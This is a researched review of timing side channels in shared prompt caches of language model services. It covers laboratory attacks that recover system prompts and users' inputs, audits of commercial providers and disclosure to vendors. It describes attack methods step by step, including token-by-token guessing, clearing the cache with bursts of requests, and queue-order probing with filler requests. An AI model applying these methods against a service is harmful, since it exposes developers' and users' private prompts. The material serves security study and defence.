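# Timing side channels in prompt caching: how shared caches in language model services can reveal users' prompts

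## How a shared prompt cache reveals what others have sent

A prompt to a large language model service consists of the user's question and any accompanying instructions and documents. Many prompts start the same way. An application may put the same ten pages of instructions before every customer's question, and a chat program resends the whole conversation at every turn. Providers therefore save the computation done on the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt starts the same way. They usually sell this as prompt caching. Customers benefit because answers start sooner and reused input can be discounted, by up to 95% at OpenAI.

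If several customers share the saved work, the faster start can reveal what others have sent. One customer can send a guess, time the response, and learn whether somebody else recently sent a text with the same beginning. Security researchers call this a timing side channel, a leak through how long a system takes rather than what it outputs. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, trace the idea back to attacks that extracted encryption keys from processor caches and private information from web caches, and to the Meltdown and Spectre attacks on processors.

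### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token of the answer. In the decoding phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token, and it consists mostly of waiting in a queue plus prefill. Any customer can measure it by limiting the answer to a single token, which makes the total response time equal to the time to first token.

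During prefill, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to retrieve information from them. During decoding, the model needs the same keys and values again for each token of the answer, so the serving software stores them in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), in what is called the KV cache. Prefix caching keeps them there after the request ends so that a later request, possibly from another user, can reuse them.

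Reusing cached keys and values doesn't make the answer worse, because nearly all chat models use causal attention, in which a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give two examples in *I Know What You Asked*. The two "do"s in "How do you do?" get different keys and values because different words precede them. The words "I enjoy" get the same keys and values in "I enjoy coding" and "I enjoy debugging".

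Suppose one customer sends "Help me translate this sentence into English" and another then sends "Help me translate this sentence into French". The first six words match, so the service can load their keys and values and start computing at "French", which is called a cache hit. A third customer sends "Translate this sentence into English". This makes the same request as the first prompt but opens with a different token, so every later token follows different text and the service can reuse nothing, which is a cache miss. The service can reuse cached work only up to the first token that differs, so changing the last word of a long prompt still leaves almost all of it reusable.

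### How services store prefixes, and for how long

Real systems can match prompts more coarsely than this example suggests. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, divides the KV cache into blocks of 16 tokens and stores only full blocks. It labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's label, so each label represents the entire prompt up to the end of that block. When a new prompt arrives, vLLM looks up its blocks from the front and stops at the first one it cannot find. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives an example with four-token blocks, in which a new prompt shares its first ten tokens with an old one, but only eight count as a hit because the third block matches in only two of its four positions. SGLang, another open-source program, keeps prefixes in a tree that branches wherever two stored prompts diverge,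 and its matches can end at any token.

Commercial services cache prompts in coarser units. On OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6, a prefix must have at least 1,024 tokens, and by default the service saves it only up to the end of a message. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists minimums of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, and the service writes an entry only at a marked breakpoint. If someone correctly guesses all but the final word of a stored prompt's last message, the service therefore reuses none of that message from the cache.

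GPU memory is scarce, and each cached token takes up about half a megabyte in a 7-billion-parameter model, so cache entries are eventually deleted. An eavesdropper can detect a prompt only while its entry remains. vLLM evicts the least recently used blocks when it needs room. Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price, and resets the timer at each use. OpenAI guarantees at least 30 minutes on its newer models and sells a 12-hour minimum. On its older models, entries last for 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, or up to 24 hours with extended retention. On Azure, Microsoft clears its in-memory caches after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, and always within an hour of last use.

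### How large the time difference is

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate the gap for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-center GPU. Computing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and the GPU performs at most 312 trillion operations a second:

(2 × 7 billion) ÷ 312 trillion per second ≈ 0.045 milliseconds

Loading a stored token means moving its key and value, each with 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers at two bytes per number, through a memory that delivers 1.5 trillion bytes a second:

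(2 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes) ÷ 1.5 trillion bytes per second ≈ 0.35 microseconds

A hit is estimated to be about 130 times as fast as a miss. For a 1,000-token prefix, a miss takes 45 milliseconds and a hit about a third of a millisecond. The estimate assumes a fully used GPU, and real misses tend to be slower. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that a 1,024-token hit on an L40S GPU let requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

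An attacker has to detect the absolute difference in response time, not the ratio, and for one token that difference is only 0.045 milliseconds. Response times over the internet vary by far more than this. If their standard deviation is 20 milliseconds, an attacker would have to average about 200,000 measurements to reduce the random error to 0.045 milliseconds. With a 1,000-token prefix, the difference is twice the standard deviation, so a single measurement is often informative.

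Measurements on live services support this, with complications. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, timed requests from a cloud machine in Virginia to several providers, using prompts that shared their first 3,891 tokens. At the provider Fireworks, hits were roughly 40 to 50 milliseconds faster than misses. This is well below the 175 milliseconds calculated for the A100, presumably because the provider's hardware is faster. The average miss at Fireworks ranged from 332 to 475 milliseconds between test runs, a spread about three times the difference between hits and misses, so Fahey alternated hits and misses instead of measuring them in separate batches. In one run at another provider, Groq, hits were slower on average than misses, although Groq's usage reports confirmed that the cache was working.

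Sometimes response times separate much more clearly. Gu and colleagues sent the same 5,000-token prompt 25 times to an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers, and recorded the processing time that the server reported. Six responses took 32 to 39 milliseconds and the other nineteen took 76 to 280. But with short prompts they did no better than chance at telling hits from misses on commercial services, and they could not reliably detect one additional cached token.

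Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, examined other factors that affect the timing gap between cache hits and misses. Longer prefixes and larger models widened it, and with a model of half a billion parameters it was negligible. A newer GPU, the H100, narrowed it by speeding up the misses. Under heavy load it disappeared because queueing delays masked the time saved. Song and colleagues had expected concurrent requests to widen the gap, but they said so only in a remark accompanying an estimate, and the later measurements suggest the opposite. Model size may also matter less in practice than in a controlled setup, since Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and the gap when they compared models at Fireworks.

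Some services charge less for reused tokens, so they report in each response how many input tokens came from the cache. If a customer can hit someone else's cache entry, this count reveals the hit directly, so the customer doesn't have to measure response times, which network noise can distort.

### Semantic caches

A semantic cache stores finished answers instead of keys and values. The software converts each new question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of earlier questions. If one is similar enough, the software returns the stored answer without running the model. "Give me suggestions for a comedy movie" and "recommend a comedy movie" would count as the same question, even though they have no prefix in common.

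A semantic cache produces a larger timing signal than a prefix cache because a hit skips all of prefill and decoding. Song and colleagues report that a hit takes a few milliseconds and a miss several seconds. The signal also does not depend on a long prompt. However, a hit shows only that someone asked about roughly the same thing, whereas a hit on a prefix cache shows that someone's text began with exactly the same tokens. An approximate match may still reveal enough if the question is about a rare disease. Entries can also remain in the cache for a long time. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists a default lifetime of seven days at one vendor, Portkey.

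### Who can hit whose entries

None of this matters to privacy unless people who distrust each other use the same cache. Gu and colleagues distinguish three levels of sharing.

With per-user sharing, a prompt can hit only cache entries that the same user created, so a fast response reveals information only about that user's own past requests.

When a cache is shared across an organization, such as a company or research group, any member's prompts can hit cache entries created by other members. An employee could test whether the chief executive has recently submitted a particular draft announcement. The organization can at least choose who shares the cache, because it decides who its members are.

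When a provider shares one cache among all customers, any customer's request can hit entries created by another customer's prompts, so an attacker needs only an ordinary account. Audits have found commercial services that share caches this way. Providers can separate caches by account, and the large ones now document that they do.

"Organization" here means whatever the provider treats as one account, and the people using that account may not trust each other. An application developer may serve thousands of strangers through a single account, and so may a relay, a company that forwards many customers' requests to a model provider. Isolating accounts from each other, even perfectly, would alone still leave all of those strangers sharing a cache.

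### Checking a text against recovering one

An attacker might have one of two aims. The first is membership inference, which means finding out whether someone else recently sent a text the attacker already has. The attacker sends the text as a probe and looks for a cache hit. OpenAI's guide warns developers about this under the name "cache-hit probing". Long documents, such as a leaked contract or the published instructions of a rival's product, work best because they give the largest time difference between a hit and a miss.

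In prompt reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover unknown text piece by piece. The attacker takes a beginning that is known or already recovered, appends a candidate for the next token, and tests for a slightly longer cache hit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token secrets, but guessing one token at a time takes, in principle, at most a million attempts.

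In practice, the shortcut depends on detecting a one-token match, the smallest possible signal, repeatedly and almost without error. A detector that raises a false alarm once in a thousand tests would produce about a hundred false alarms among 100,000 candidate tokens, and a single wrong token ends the attack because no later guess that builds on it can match. Block storage makes the attack harder. With 16-token blocks, an attacker can't detect a correct guess until it fills a whole block, and there are 10<sup>80</sup> ways to fill one. Sun and Xiao note that extraction also requires the victim's blocks to stay cached over many probes. Researchers have reconstructed prompts in the laboratory, but finding that a service leaks membership does not establish that anyone could reconstruct prompts there.

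Reconstructing a prompt becomes more like testing whether a guessed prompt was sent when the attacker already knows most of the text. If an application puts every request in a known template where only a patient's name changes, an attacker with a list of a thousand names can attempt reconstruction with a thousand membership tests, one for each name. Gu and colleagues failed to extract prompts themselves, but they suggest that extraction may be easier with such templates.

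In both kinds of attack, timing a text also adds it to the cache, because the attacker has to send it and the service stores it like any other prompt. If the attacker sends it again, the response comes back fast whether or not the victim ever sent the text. The attacker therefore gets only one useful measurement per candidate text and can't reduce noise by repeating the measurement and averaging. Researchers auditing a service can collect hundreds of clean measurements by playing both victim and attacker and using a fresh random text for every trial.

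Waiting for the probe to expire does not help much either, because the victim's entry is subject to the same rules and will usually be gone by then. The attacker has to hope that the victim sends the text again, which may never happen with a private question asked once. But a busy application sends its standing instructions with every request, so an attacker who can clear the cache, or wait for it to clear, can make as many fresh attempts as needed.

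## The first attacks in the laboratory, 2024

Three research groups built working attacks on shared caches in 2024. They worked mostly on their own machines, with open-source serving software, and played both victim and attacker.

### Recovering a system prompt one token at a time

Song and colleagues targeted a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer puts before every conversation. Many developers treat these instructions as a trade secret. The researchers built a chatbot on SGLang and let the attacker reach the server either through the chatbot, which puts the system prompt before each message, or directly, with requests that contain only the attacker's text. The attacker can therefore put the system prompt into the cache at any time by sending the chatbot a message, and then probe for it with direct requests.

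The attacker chooses probes with a small language model, trained on other system prompts, that predicts the next token from the text recovered so far. The attacker sends that text with the predicted token added and measures the time to first token. Because the server's speed drifts, the attacker also times the same text with a very rare token added instead, which almost certainly misses the cache, and compares the two times. If the predicted token gets a clearly faster response, the attacker keeps it and moves to the next position. Otherwise, the attacker lowers that token's probability and samples another. The attacker clears old entries from memory, including those left by earlier guesses, by sending a burst of unrelated requests. Clearing the entries took about five seconds and worked in all 10,000 trials.

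On a 70-billion-parameter model, a single comparison recognized 88% of one-token hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits. Repeating the comparison and taking a vote raised the share of hits recognized to 99% and cut the share of misses mistaken for hits to 0.3%. The attacker was on the same local network as the server, so there was little network noise to hide such a small timing difference.

In the latest version of the paper, from October 2025, the complete attack has a recovery accuracy of 89.0%. The attacker needs an average of 5.57 guesses per recovered token, and each guess takes about 20 queries, for a total of about 111 queries per token. The figures in earlier versions differ.

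The attack recovered only short stretches of text. Song and colleagues tried it on 200 system prompts, giving up on a prompt after 80 failed guesses at one position. In the 100 prompts where it did best, it recovered an average of 11.58 tokens, less than a typical sentence. The longest recovery was 81 tokens from the instructions of a travel-planning assistant, and it took 10,260 queries. Song and colleagues attribute this limit to the predictor rather than the timing, and expect a better predictor to recover more. But system prompts usually open with their most conventional text, so the parts a developer most wants to hide may be harder to predict.

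### Medical questions and uploaded documents

Song and colleagues also attacked a semantic cache built with the open-source program GPTCache. The attacker wants to know whether a user has asked about a particular person and illness, such as by requesting a meeting agenda on the treatment of Alice's heart disease. The researchers chose probes that paraphrased what a user would typically write but differed enough not to hit one another's cache entries.

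With one probe, the attack detected 407 of 500 such requests (81.4%). With five, it detected 477 (95.4%). The average false positive rate was 4.5% with one probe and 5.6% with five, but half of the requests in those averages were unrelated to the topic. When the user had asked about the right person but a different illness, five probes gave a false alarm 15.2% of the time. An attacker who knows that a user asked about Alice's health and tries twenty illnesses, with five probes each, should therefore expect about three false alarms along with the correct answer.

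Song and colleagues also tested the attack on a live commercial service. They wrote an application that summarizes PDF files with DeepSeek's chat model and sends all its users' requests through one DeepSeek account. The attacker had a list of 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens each. The victim uploaded 100 of them, and the attacker then submitted each of the 200 once and timed the responses. To measure false positives, the researchers repeated the probing after the victim had uploaded 100 documents that were not on the list. The attack reached 89% accuracy with 5% false positives.

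This kind of membership inference could harm a law firm if its opponents learned that it was studying documents about a particular merger. False positives matter more when the victim has uploaded few of the documents being tested. If the victim had uploaded only one of the 200 documents, a 5% false positive rate would produce about ten false alarms.

On August 29, 2024, Song and colleagues also surveyed eleven commercial services. They sent each service a prompt of 200 to 2,000 tokens, repeated it, and checked whether responses to the repeats began sooner. They set the models to vary their wording, so that differing answers would show the service wasn't returning a stored answer. Responses to repeats began sooner at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, DeepInfra, Moonshot, Fireworks and SiliconFlow, often by several hundred milliseconds. They found no such effect for Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen,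 Baidu's Ernie or Groq.

Song and colleagues describe the result as cache sharing, but the test they describe involves no second customer. It shows that seven services cached prompts, but not which customers could hit the cached entries. They reported the finding to OpenAI, where the time difference had become unstable by late December 2024, although the service still indicated that its cache was working. For semantic caches, they relied on documentation, which listed the feature for Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Alibaba's cloud platform but not for Google's Vertex AI.

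### Reading the order of the answers

Wu and colleagues presented their attack, PromptPeek, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. It relies on the order in which answers return and doesn't require timing. When several requests are waiting, SGLang by default serves those with the longest cached prefix first, a rule called longest prefix match. A single extra matching token moves a request up the queue, which the attacker can detect even though the token saves only a fraction of a millisecond.

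Suppose the victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are". The attacker uses their own language model to generate candidates for the next token, here "a", "an" and "the". The attacker sends these three candidates in the middle of many identical filler requests, "Imagine you are %". The first fillers keep the server busy, so the later requests have to queue, and they also put "Imagine you are %" into the cache. The remaining fillers then match a cached text in full. So does "Imagine you are an", because of the victim's prompt. The other two candidates match one token less, so they go to the back of the queue. If one candidate's answer comes back among the fillers' answers and the other two come last, that candidate is correct.

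Before starting on a new prompt, the attacker fills the GPU's memory with unrelated text so that the server discards its old cache entries. The attacker then waits for users to send new prompts and works on reconstructing one of them until the server evicts it. The attacker generally can't choose whose prompt it is, unless the prompt contains a name or an account number.

Wu and colleagues tested three scenarios with the model Llama2-13B on one A100 GPU. They used 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace, 153 role-playing prompts and 1,000 short instructions.

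| What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants | Reported success | Average share of text recovered | Candidate requests per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | The whole prompt | 95% | 81% | 126–212 |
| The template | The user's input | 99% | 99% | 50–132 |
| The user's input and the answer | The template | 98% | 91% | 18–59 |

The success rates include partial recoveries. An attacker who knew nothing about the marketplace prompts recovered 56 of the 180 completely and 102 in part, and failed on 22.

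The request counts leave out the fillers. According to Wu and colleagues, the fillers before the candidates and those after them must each outnumber the server's largest batch, which was 16 requests. In the tests behind these counts, they sent one candidate at a time, so each counted request would have needed more than 30 uncounted ones. In one example, an attacker who knew the template of a fitness prompt recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 candidate requests. With fillers, the total would be about 2,000. Fillers take little compute to process, but they would still count toward a limit on requests per minute. Sending candidates in larger groups reduces the number of fillers needed per candidate.

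The attack found more than 90% of tokens with fewer than ten candidates each, so a few very hard tokens account for most of the requests. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. Connecting words such as "how" and "the" are easy to predict, while names and other private details are hard, which is why the table shows fewer requests for templates than for users' inputs.

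PromptPeek depends on a scheduling rule that lets cache hits change the order in which requests are handled. If a server handles requests in order of arrival, the attacker has to go back to timing. The attack also needs the victim's prompt to stay in memory. Recovered prompts became shorter once more than 200 users were active, and at the rate Wu and colleagues assumed, 200 users together send less than one request per second. Reducing the GPU's memory below 70 gigabytes had a similar effect. With a newer model that needs less memory per token, more tokens fit in the cache, and the attack recovered all 153 role-playing prompts completely. Some servers also move cache entries to ordinary memory or disk, which would keep them available for longer. In a large cloud service, the attacker must also reach the same GPU as the victim, a problem Wu and colleagues left to future work.

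Both groups reported their findings before publication. In September 2024, Song and colleagues contacted SGLang, GPTCache, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. SGLang's developers replied that two groups had reported the problem within the same week, and began working with them on a fix. Wu and colleagues notified SGLang, OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. ByteDance, where three of the paper's authors work, acknowledged the side channel.

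### Guessing a form field by field

Zheng and colleagues attacked vLLM, which caches prompts in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker cannot confirm a guess one token at a time. In their attack, InputSnatch, the attacker instead guesses whole fields of a form. Their example is a medical consultation service where patients enter their age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration of illness and main concern. The application inserts the answers into a hidden template, always in the same order.

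The attacker starts with age and gender, which have few possible values. Once a guess hits the cache, the attacker keeps that value and moves to the next field, using the values already found to guess likely diseases and symptoms. Response time also reveals how far a guess matched. For a prompt of *n* tokens, of which *k* come from the cache, Zheng and colleagues model prefill time as proportional to (*n* − *k*) × *n*. The attacker knows *n*, so they can estimate *k* from the measured time. With enough calibration measurements, the researchers inferred the exact number of matching blocks about 87% of the time. Accuracy for whole fields was higher, at least 97%, because a field usually spans several blocks.

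The researchers learned likely values from a public collection of conversations between doctors and patients. They tested the attack on 200 records from the same collection and 200 that GPT-4 wrote. Without limits on time or requests, their most thorough method recovered every field in 49% of cases, but it averaged about 500,000 attempts. They then limited the attack to five minutes and 5,000 requests per minute, with a cache of 250,000 tokens. Under these limits, the best recovery rates were 62% for the disease, 13.5% for the symptoms and 12.5% for the complete form, though no single method achieved all three. A fine-tuned language model found the disease in 54% of cases without limits but recovered nothing with them.

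Guessing random values from the training data found the disease in 45.5% of cases under the same limits. Much of the success therefore came from the answers being common, and patients with unusual conditions would be better protected than the averages suggest.

Zheng and colleagues tested their attack on semantic caches in a simulated legal advice service. Their software grouped 200,000 real legal questions by meaning and generated probes from each group, keeping every new probe different from earlier ones. The share of users' questions it matched ranged from 43% in infringement cases to 100% in areas such as traffic accidents. They acknowledge that they can't link recovered inputs to particular users and that this severely limits how an attacker could use those inputs.

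Song and colleagues object that InputSnatch works only when the attacker already knows the structure of the input, whereas their own attack on system prompts needs no template. They are right, although their own semantic attack also starts from a known sentence with blanks for the name and the illness. They also say that InputSnatch ignores interference from the attacker's own queries. InputSnatch does space its guesses apart to avoid this, but it has no method for clearing the cache.

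### The dispute over practicality

Gu and colleagues, who later audited commercial services, considered these attacks unlikely to threaten real users. They pointed out that the experiments had no network delay, that the attacker knew what kind of prompts to expect and could clear the cache, and that recovering one token took more than 200 measurements.

The later version of Song and colleagues' paper gives a lower figure of 111 queries, but this covers only tokens that the attack recovered. In a simulation in the same paper, the attack averaged 119 queries per recovered token, or 215 per token when failed positions were included. The attack is inexpensive in either case. At March 2025 prices, Song and colleagues estimated that recovering a token cost between 0.1 and 16 cents, depending on the model.

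They also showed that an attacker can clear the cache with ordinary requests, without the administrator's command that SGLang provides for this. They tested this on their own server and, for ethical reasons, did not try to force entries out of commercial systems.

Network delay remains a serious obstacle to reconstructing prompts. The DeepSeek test worked over the internet because the documents were at least 12,000 tokens long. Song and colleagues estimate that a cache hit on a single token changes the response time of a 70-billion-parameter model by only 0.45 milliseconds. If response times had a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, an attacker would need about 2,000 measurements per guess, compared with the 20 queries Song and colleagues used on a local network. They leave noise reduction for remote attacks to future research. Network noise should affect PromptPeek less, because a cache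 hit moves a request ahead of many others, but Wu and colleagues tested it only locally.

The objection about known prompts also stands. Song and colleagues drew their 200 target prompts at random from a public dataset of more than 350,000 artificial system prompts and trained the predictor on the rest. They show that the dataset is varied, but the predictor was still trained on prompts produced in the same way as the targets.

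### Cheaper guesses and wider reach in 2026

*OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later reduced the number of guesses. It used the same signal as PromptPeek but trained the attacker's language model first on questions from the victim's field, such as medicine or finance, and then on words the model had ranked as unlikely, because these are often the sensitive ones. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of requests per token fell from 241 to 19 on financial questions, from 42 to 22 on medical licensing exam questions, and from 629 to 209 on medical research questions. Most of the improvement came from the first step, which alone brought the average on financial questions down to 21.

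OptiLeak reduces the number of requests an attack needs only if the attacker knows what the victim is likely to write about. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on finance and used it on the medical research questions, the attack needed 54% more requests than it did without training.

Another attack works on text that prefix attacks can't reach. Many applications retrieve documents relevant to a user's question and insert them into the prompt after instructions or conversation history specific to that user. An attacker who guesses the document but not the private text before it gets no prefix hit. Sun, Liu and colleagues measured this with a 300-token document in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026). A correct guess saved 17.68 milliseconds when the preceding text also matched and 0.06 milliseconds when it did not.

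Newer software such as LMCache can reuse a stored document wherever it appears in a prompt, which Song and colleagues had identified as another possible source of leaks. The software loads complete chunks from the cache and recomputes the leftover tokens, so response time depends on how the private text and the document line up. Sun and colleagues use this timing in an attack called SpliceLeak, first to infer the length of the private text and then to guess its tokens from last to first. They generate candidate tokens with a language model and confirm them by response time. On vLLM combined with LMCache, they report a timing signal of 104 milliseconds, as few as 63 requests per token, and success rates of up to 100% when the private text had a limited number of possible values. Servers that reuse only prefixes are not vulnerable to this attack.

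## Audits of commercial services, 2024 to 2026

The laboratory attacks all assume that the attacker and the victim share a cache. Song and colleagues' survey of eleven services did not establish whether different customers share one in practice, because it involved only one customer. Gu and colleagues tested this in September and October 2024 by auditing 17 providers from clients in California, using separate accounts for victim and attacker. They designed the audit to control the risk of a false alarm.

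### How the audit works

The audit compares response times for cache misses and cache hits. To produce a miss, the attacker's account sends a fresh random prompt and measures the time to first token. To produce a hit, the victim's account first sends a random prompt, and the attacker's account then sends one with the same beginning and takes the same measurement. A provider may spread requests over several servers with separate caches, and the attacker can get a hit only on a server that has already processed the victim's prompt. The victim's account therefore sends the prompt 1, 5 or 25 times in a row.

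Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenizers turn into 5,000 tokens. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens is below 10<sup>-25</sup>, so a prompt meant to miss the cache almost never hits it by accident. In most tests, the attacker's prompt repeated the victim's first 4,750 tokens and ended with 250 different ones.

The null hypothesis is that the provider does not share cached prompts between the victim's and attacker's accounts. If this is true, both procedures produce only cache misses, and their response times come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues collected 250 response times from each procedure, in random order so that changes in server load would affect both sets alike.

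They compared the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible cutoff time, the test takes the share of attempted hits that finished by then and subtracts the share of misses that did. The largest difference is the test statistic, *D*. The test is one-sided because it counts only differences in which the attempted hits are faster. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, which is useful because response times tend to include a few very slow outliers.

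The p-value is the probability of getting a *D* at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. With 250 samples on each side, it is roughly:

p ≈ exp(−250 × *D*²)

Gu and colleagues required p to be below 10<sup>-8</sup>, which means that 250 × *D*² must exceed 18.4, so *D* must be at least about 0.27. For example, if half of the misses finish within 400 milliseconds, the audit detects caching when at least 77% of the attempted hits finish within that time. When they ran several tests on one service, they divided the threshold for p by up to six, which raises the required *D* to about 0.28.

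An audit this strict rarely produces a false positive, but it can miss a cache. If only one in ten attempted hits reached the server holding the cached prompt, *D* would be about 0.10, even if those hits were much faster than every miss. The p-value would then be about 0.08, far above the threshold.

The researchers tested each service in up to four stages, continuing only if the previous stage had detected caching. They first sent identical prompts from one account, then prompts with the same beginning but different endings. The third stage used two users in the same organization, if the provider offered organizations, and the fourth used two users in different organizations. A test with 25 victim requests per sample used about 34 million tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the inexpensive chat models they chose.

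### Caching at eight providers, global sharing at seven

Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache among all customers of at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within each organization.

| Provider | Model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | Average precision |
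|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | Global | 25 | 0.80 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 5 | 0.84 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 1 | 0.77 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 5 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | Global | 25 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 1 | 0.90 |
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | Global | 1 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Organization | 1 | 0.84 |
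| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | Organization | 1 | 0.79 |

The last two rows serve as a check on the method. Anthropic and OpenAI had already documented that organizations had separate caches, and the audit found the same.

Average precision measures how well an attacker could tell hits from misses. Suppose the attacker picks a cutoff time and labels every faster response a hit. Precision is the share of those labels that are correct, and recall is the share of attempted hits that the attacker labels as hits. Average precision is the mean precision across all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 0.5, because half of the samples were attempted hits.

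Most services scored near 0.8. Their fastest responses were almost always hits, so an attacker who counted only those as hits would rarely be wrong but would overlook many hits. At Replicate, where the researchers used times reported by the server, every attempted hit was faster than every miss. A real attacker would usually have lower precision than these scores suggest, because most of the texts they test would not be in the cache.

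The risk also depends on how many times the victim sends a prompt. On the two embedding services, the audit detected nothing when the victim sent each prompt once or five times. A private document submitted once would therefore have been harder to detect there than instructions that an application sent repeatedly all day.

At Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, average precision was fairly high and stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell toward chance below that. It also fell to chance when Gu and colleagues kept the prompts at 1,000 tokens and shortened the part that matched.

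These results show that an attacker who already held a long text could have checked whether another customer had recently sent it, but not that the attacker could have recovered an unknown text. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct text token by token but failed because they could not reliably detect a one-token match, though they left open whether others might succeed.

The audit detected no caching at Amazon Bedrock, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI or Together AI. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclosed this and said they audited Together AI with the same procedure as the other services and did not share the results with the company before publication.

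A timing test can miss a cache, as it did at DeepSeek. The company had announced a prompt cache and reported the number of cached tokens in each response. From these counts, the researchers confirmed that they were getting hits, yet hits and misses took about equally long (p = 0.75). They also used the counts to confirm DeepSeek's statement that each user had a separate cache. Song and colleagues had measured faster responses to repeated prompts at DeepSeek weeks earlier, so the timing signal may have depended on the prompts or on conditions at the time.

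### What caching revealed about an OpenAI model

The audit also revealed information about the design of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. This model converts text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Software uses embeddings to search for related texts.

Embedding models come in two main designs. In an encoder, each token can draw on both earlier and later tokens, so changing the last word of a text changes the keys and values of all the words before it, and the service can't reuse them. Decoder-only models use causal attention, as nearly all chat models do. Each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so the service can still reuse the keys and values for the unchanged beginning of a text. OpenAI had not disclosed which design this embedding model used.

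Gu and colleagues got cache hits from text-embedding-3-small when two prompts had the same beginning but different endings. This implies that the model is decoder-only if it is a Transformer. Some other designs, such as recurrent networks that read strictly from left to right, could also reuse a saved beginning.

The researchers confirmed that changing the ending of a text changed its embedding. This ruled out the possibility that the responses were fast because OpenAI stored finished embeddings and returned them for similar texts.

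They also noticed that when they sent the same prompt repeatedly, the embeddings in fast responses differed slightly from those in most slow ones. In one series, the first number was 0.00534875 in most slow responses and 0.00535751 in the fast ones. They suggest that OpenAI may have stored the keys and values at lower numerical precision, which would change the result slightly. If the service had returned a copy of an earlier embedding, the first fast response should have matched one of the nine responses before it, but it matched none.

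OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed the finding. Its model page, *text-embedding-3-small*, describes the model as an improved version of the earlier ada embedding model and gives the price, but not the architecture. Separating customers' caches would not have kept the architecture secret, since anyone can run the same test within a single account.

### Disclosure and current policies

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported their results to every provider where they had detected caching, then waited at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper appeared.

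OpenAI now states that organizations do not share caches and that cached prompts cannot be reused across regional processing boundaries. It also recommends that developers separate their own users by sending a different cache key for each one, to "help prevent cache-hit probing".

Anthropic also states that organizations never share caches. On its own service and some partner platforms, it further separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organization. Caches on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud are separated only by organization.

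Fireworks, one of the seven providers with global sharing in 2024, now keeps a separate cache for each account on its serverless service, where customers share hardware. It gives timing attacks as a reason. A customer who rents a dedicated deployment gets one cache for all its requests by default. Fireworks acknowledges "a minor risk of a timing attack" if that customer serves several parties, and offers an optional key to separate their caches.

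Weights & Biases, which sells access to models, does not separate customers' caches by default. According to its documentation, requests with identical beginnings may reuse a cache on shared infrastructure. Customers can keep their entries separate from those of others by setting a value called a cache salt.

### Relays put customers back into one cache

Giving each account its own cache does not protect the customers of a relay that uses one provider account for all of them. OpenRouter, a large relay, normally forwards requests this way.

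In November and December 2025, Fahey tested one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks to see whether this had reopened the leak. The tests used 250 pairs of hits and misses per setup and the same threshold of 10<sup>-8</sup> as the earlier audit. Fahey also looked at the cached-token counts that some responses included.

When two accounts reached the providers directly, Fahey found no sharing at any of the three. This included Fireworks, so its newer policy seems to have worked. Through OpenRouter's default mode, two accounts shared a cache at all three:

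- At Groq, the counts showed a hit in every cross-account test, although the timing difference was not statistically significant.
- At Fireworks, timing alone revealed the sharing, with a p-value of about 4 × 10<sup>-15</sup>.
- At OpenAI, the counts showed hits in only 4.8% of tests. This falls short of Fahey's own rule for a detection, which required hits in more than half, but random prompts of this length would not match by accident.

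OpenRouter also lets customers supply their own provider keys. With those keys, Fahey found no sharing between accounts at any of the three. This suggests that sharing occurs because customers otherwise use a common provider account.

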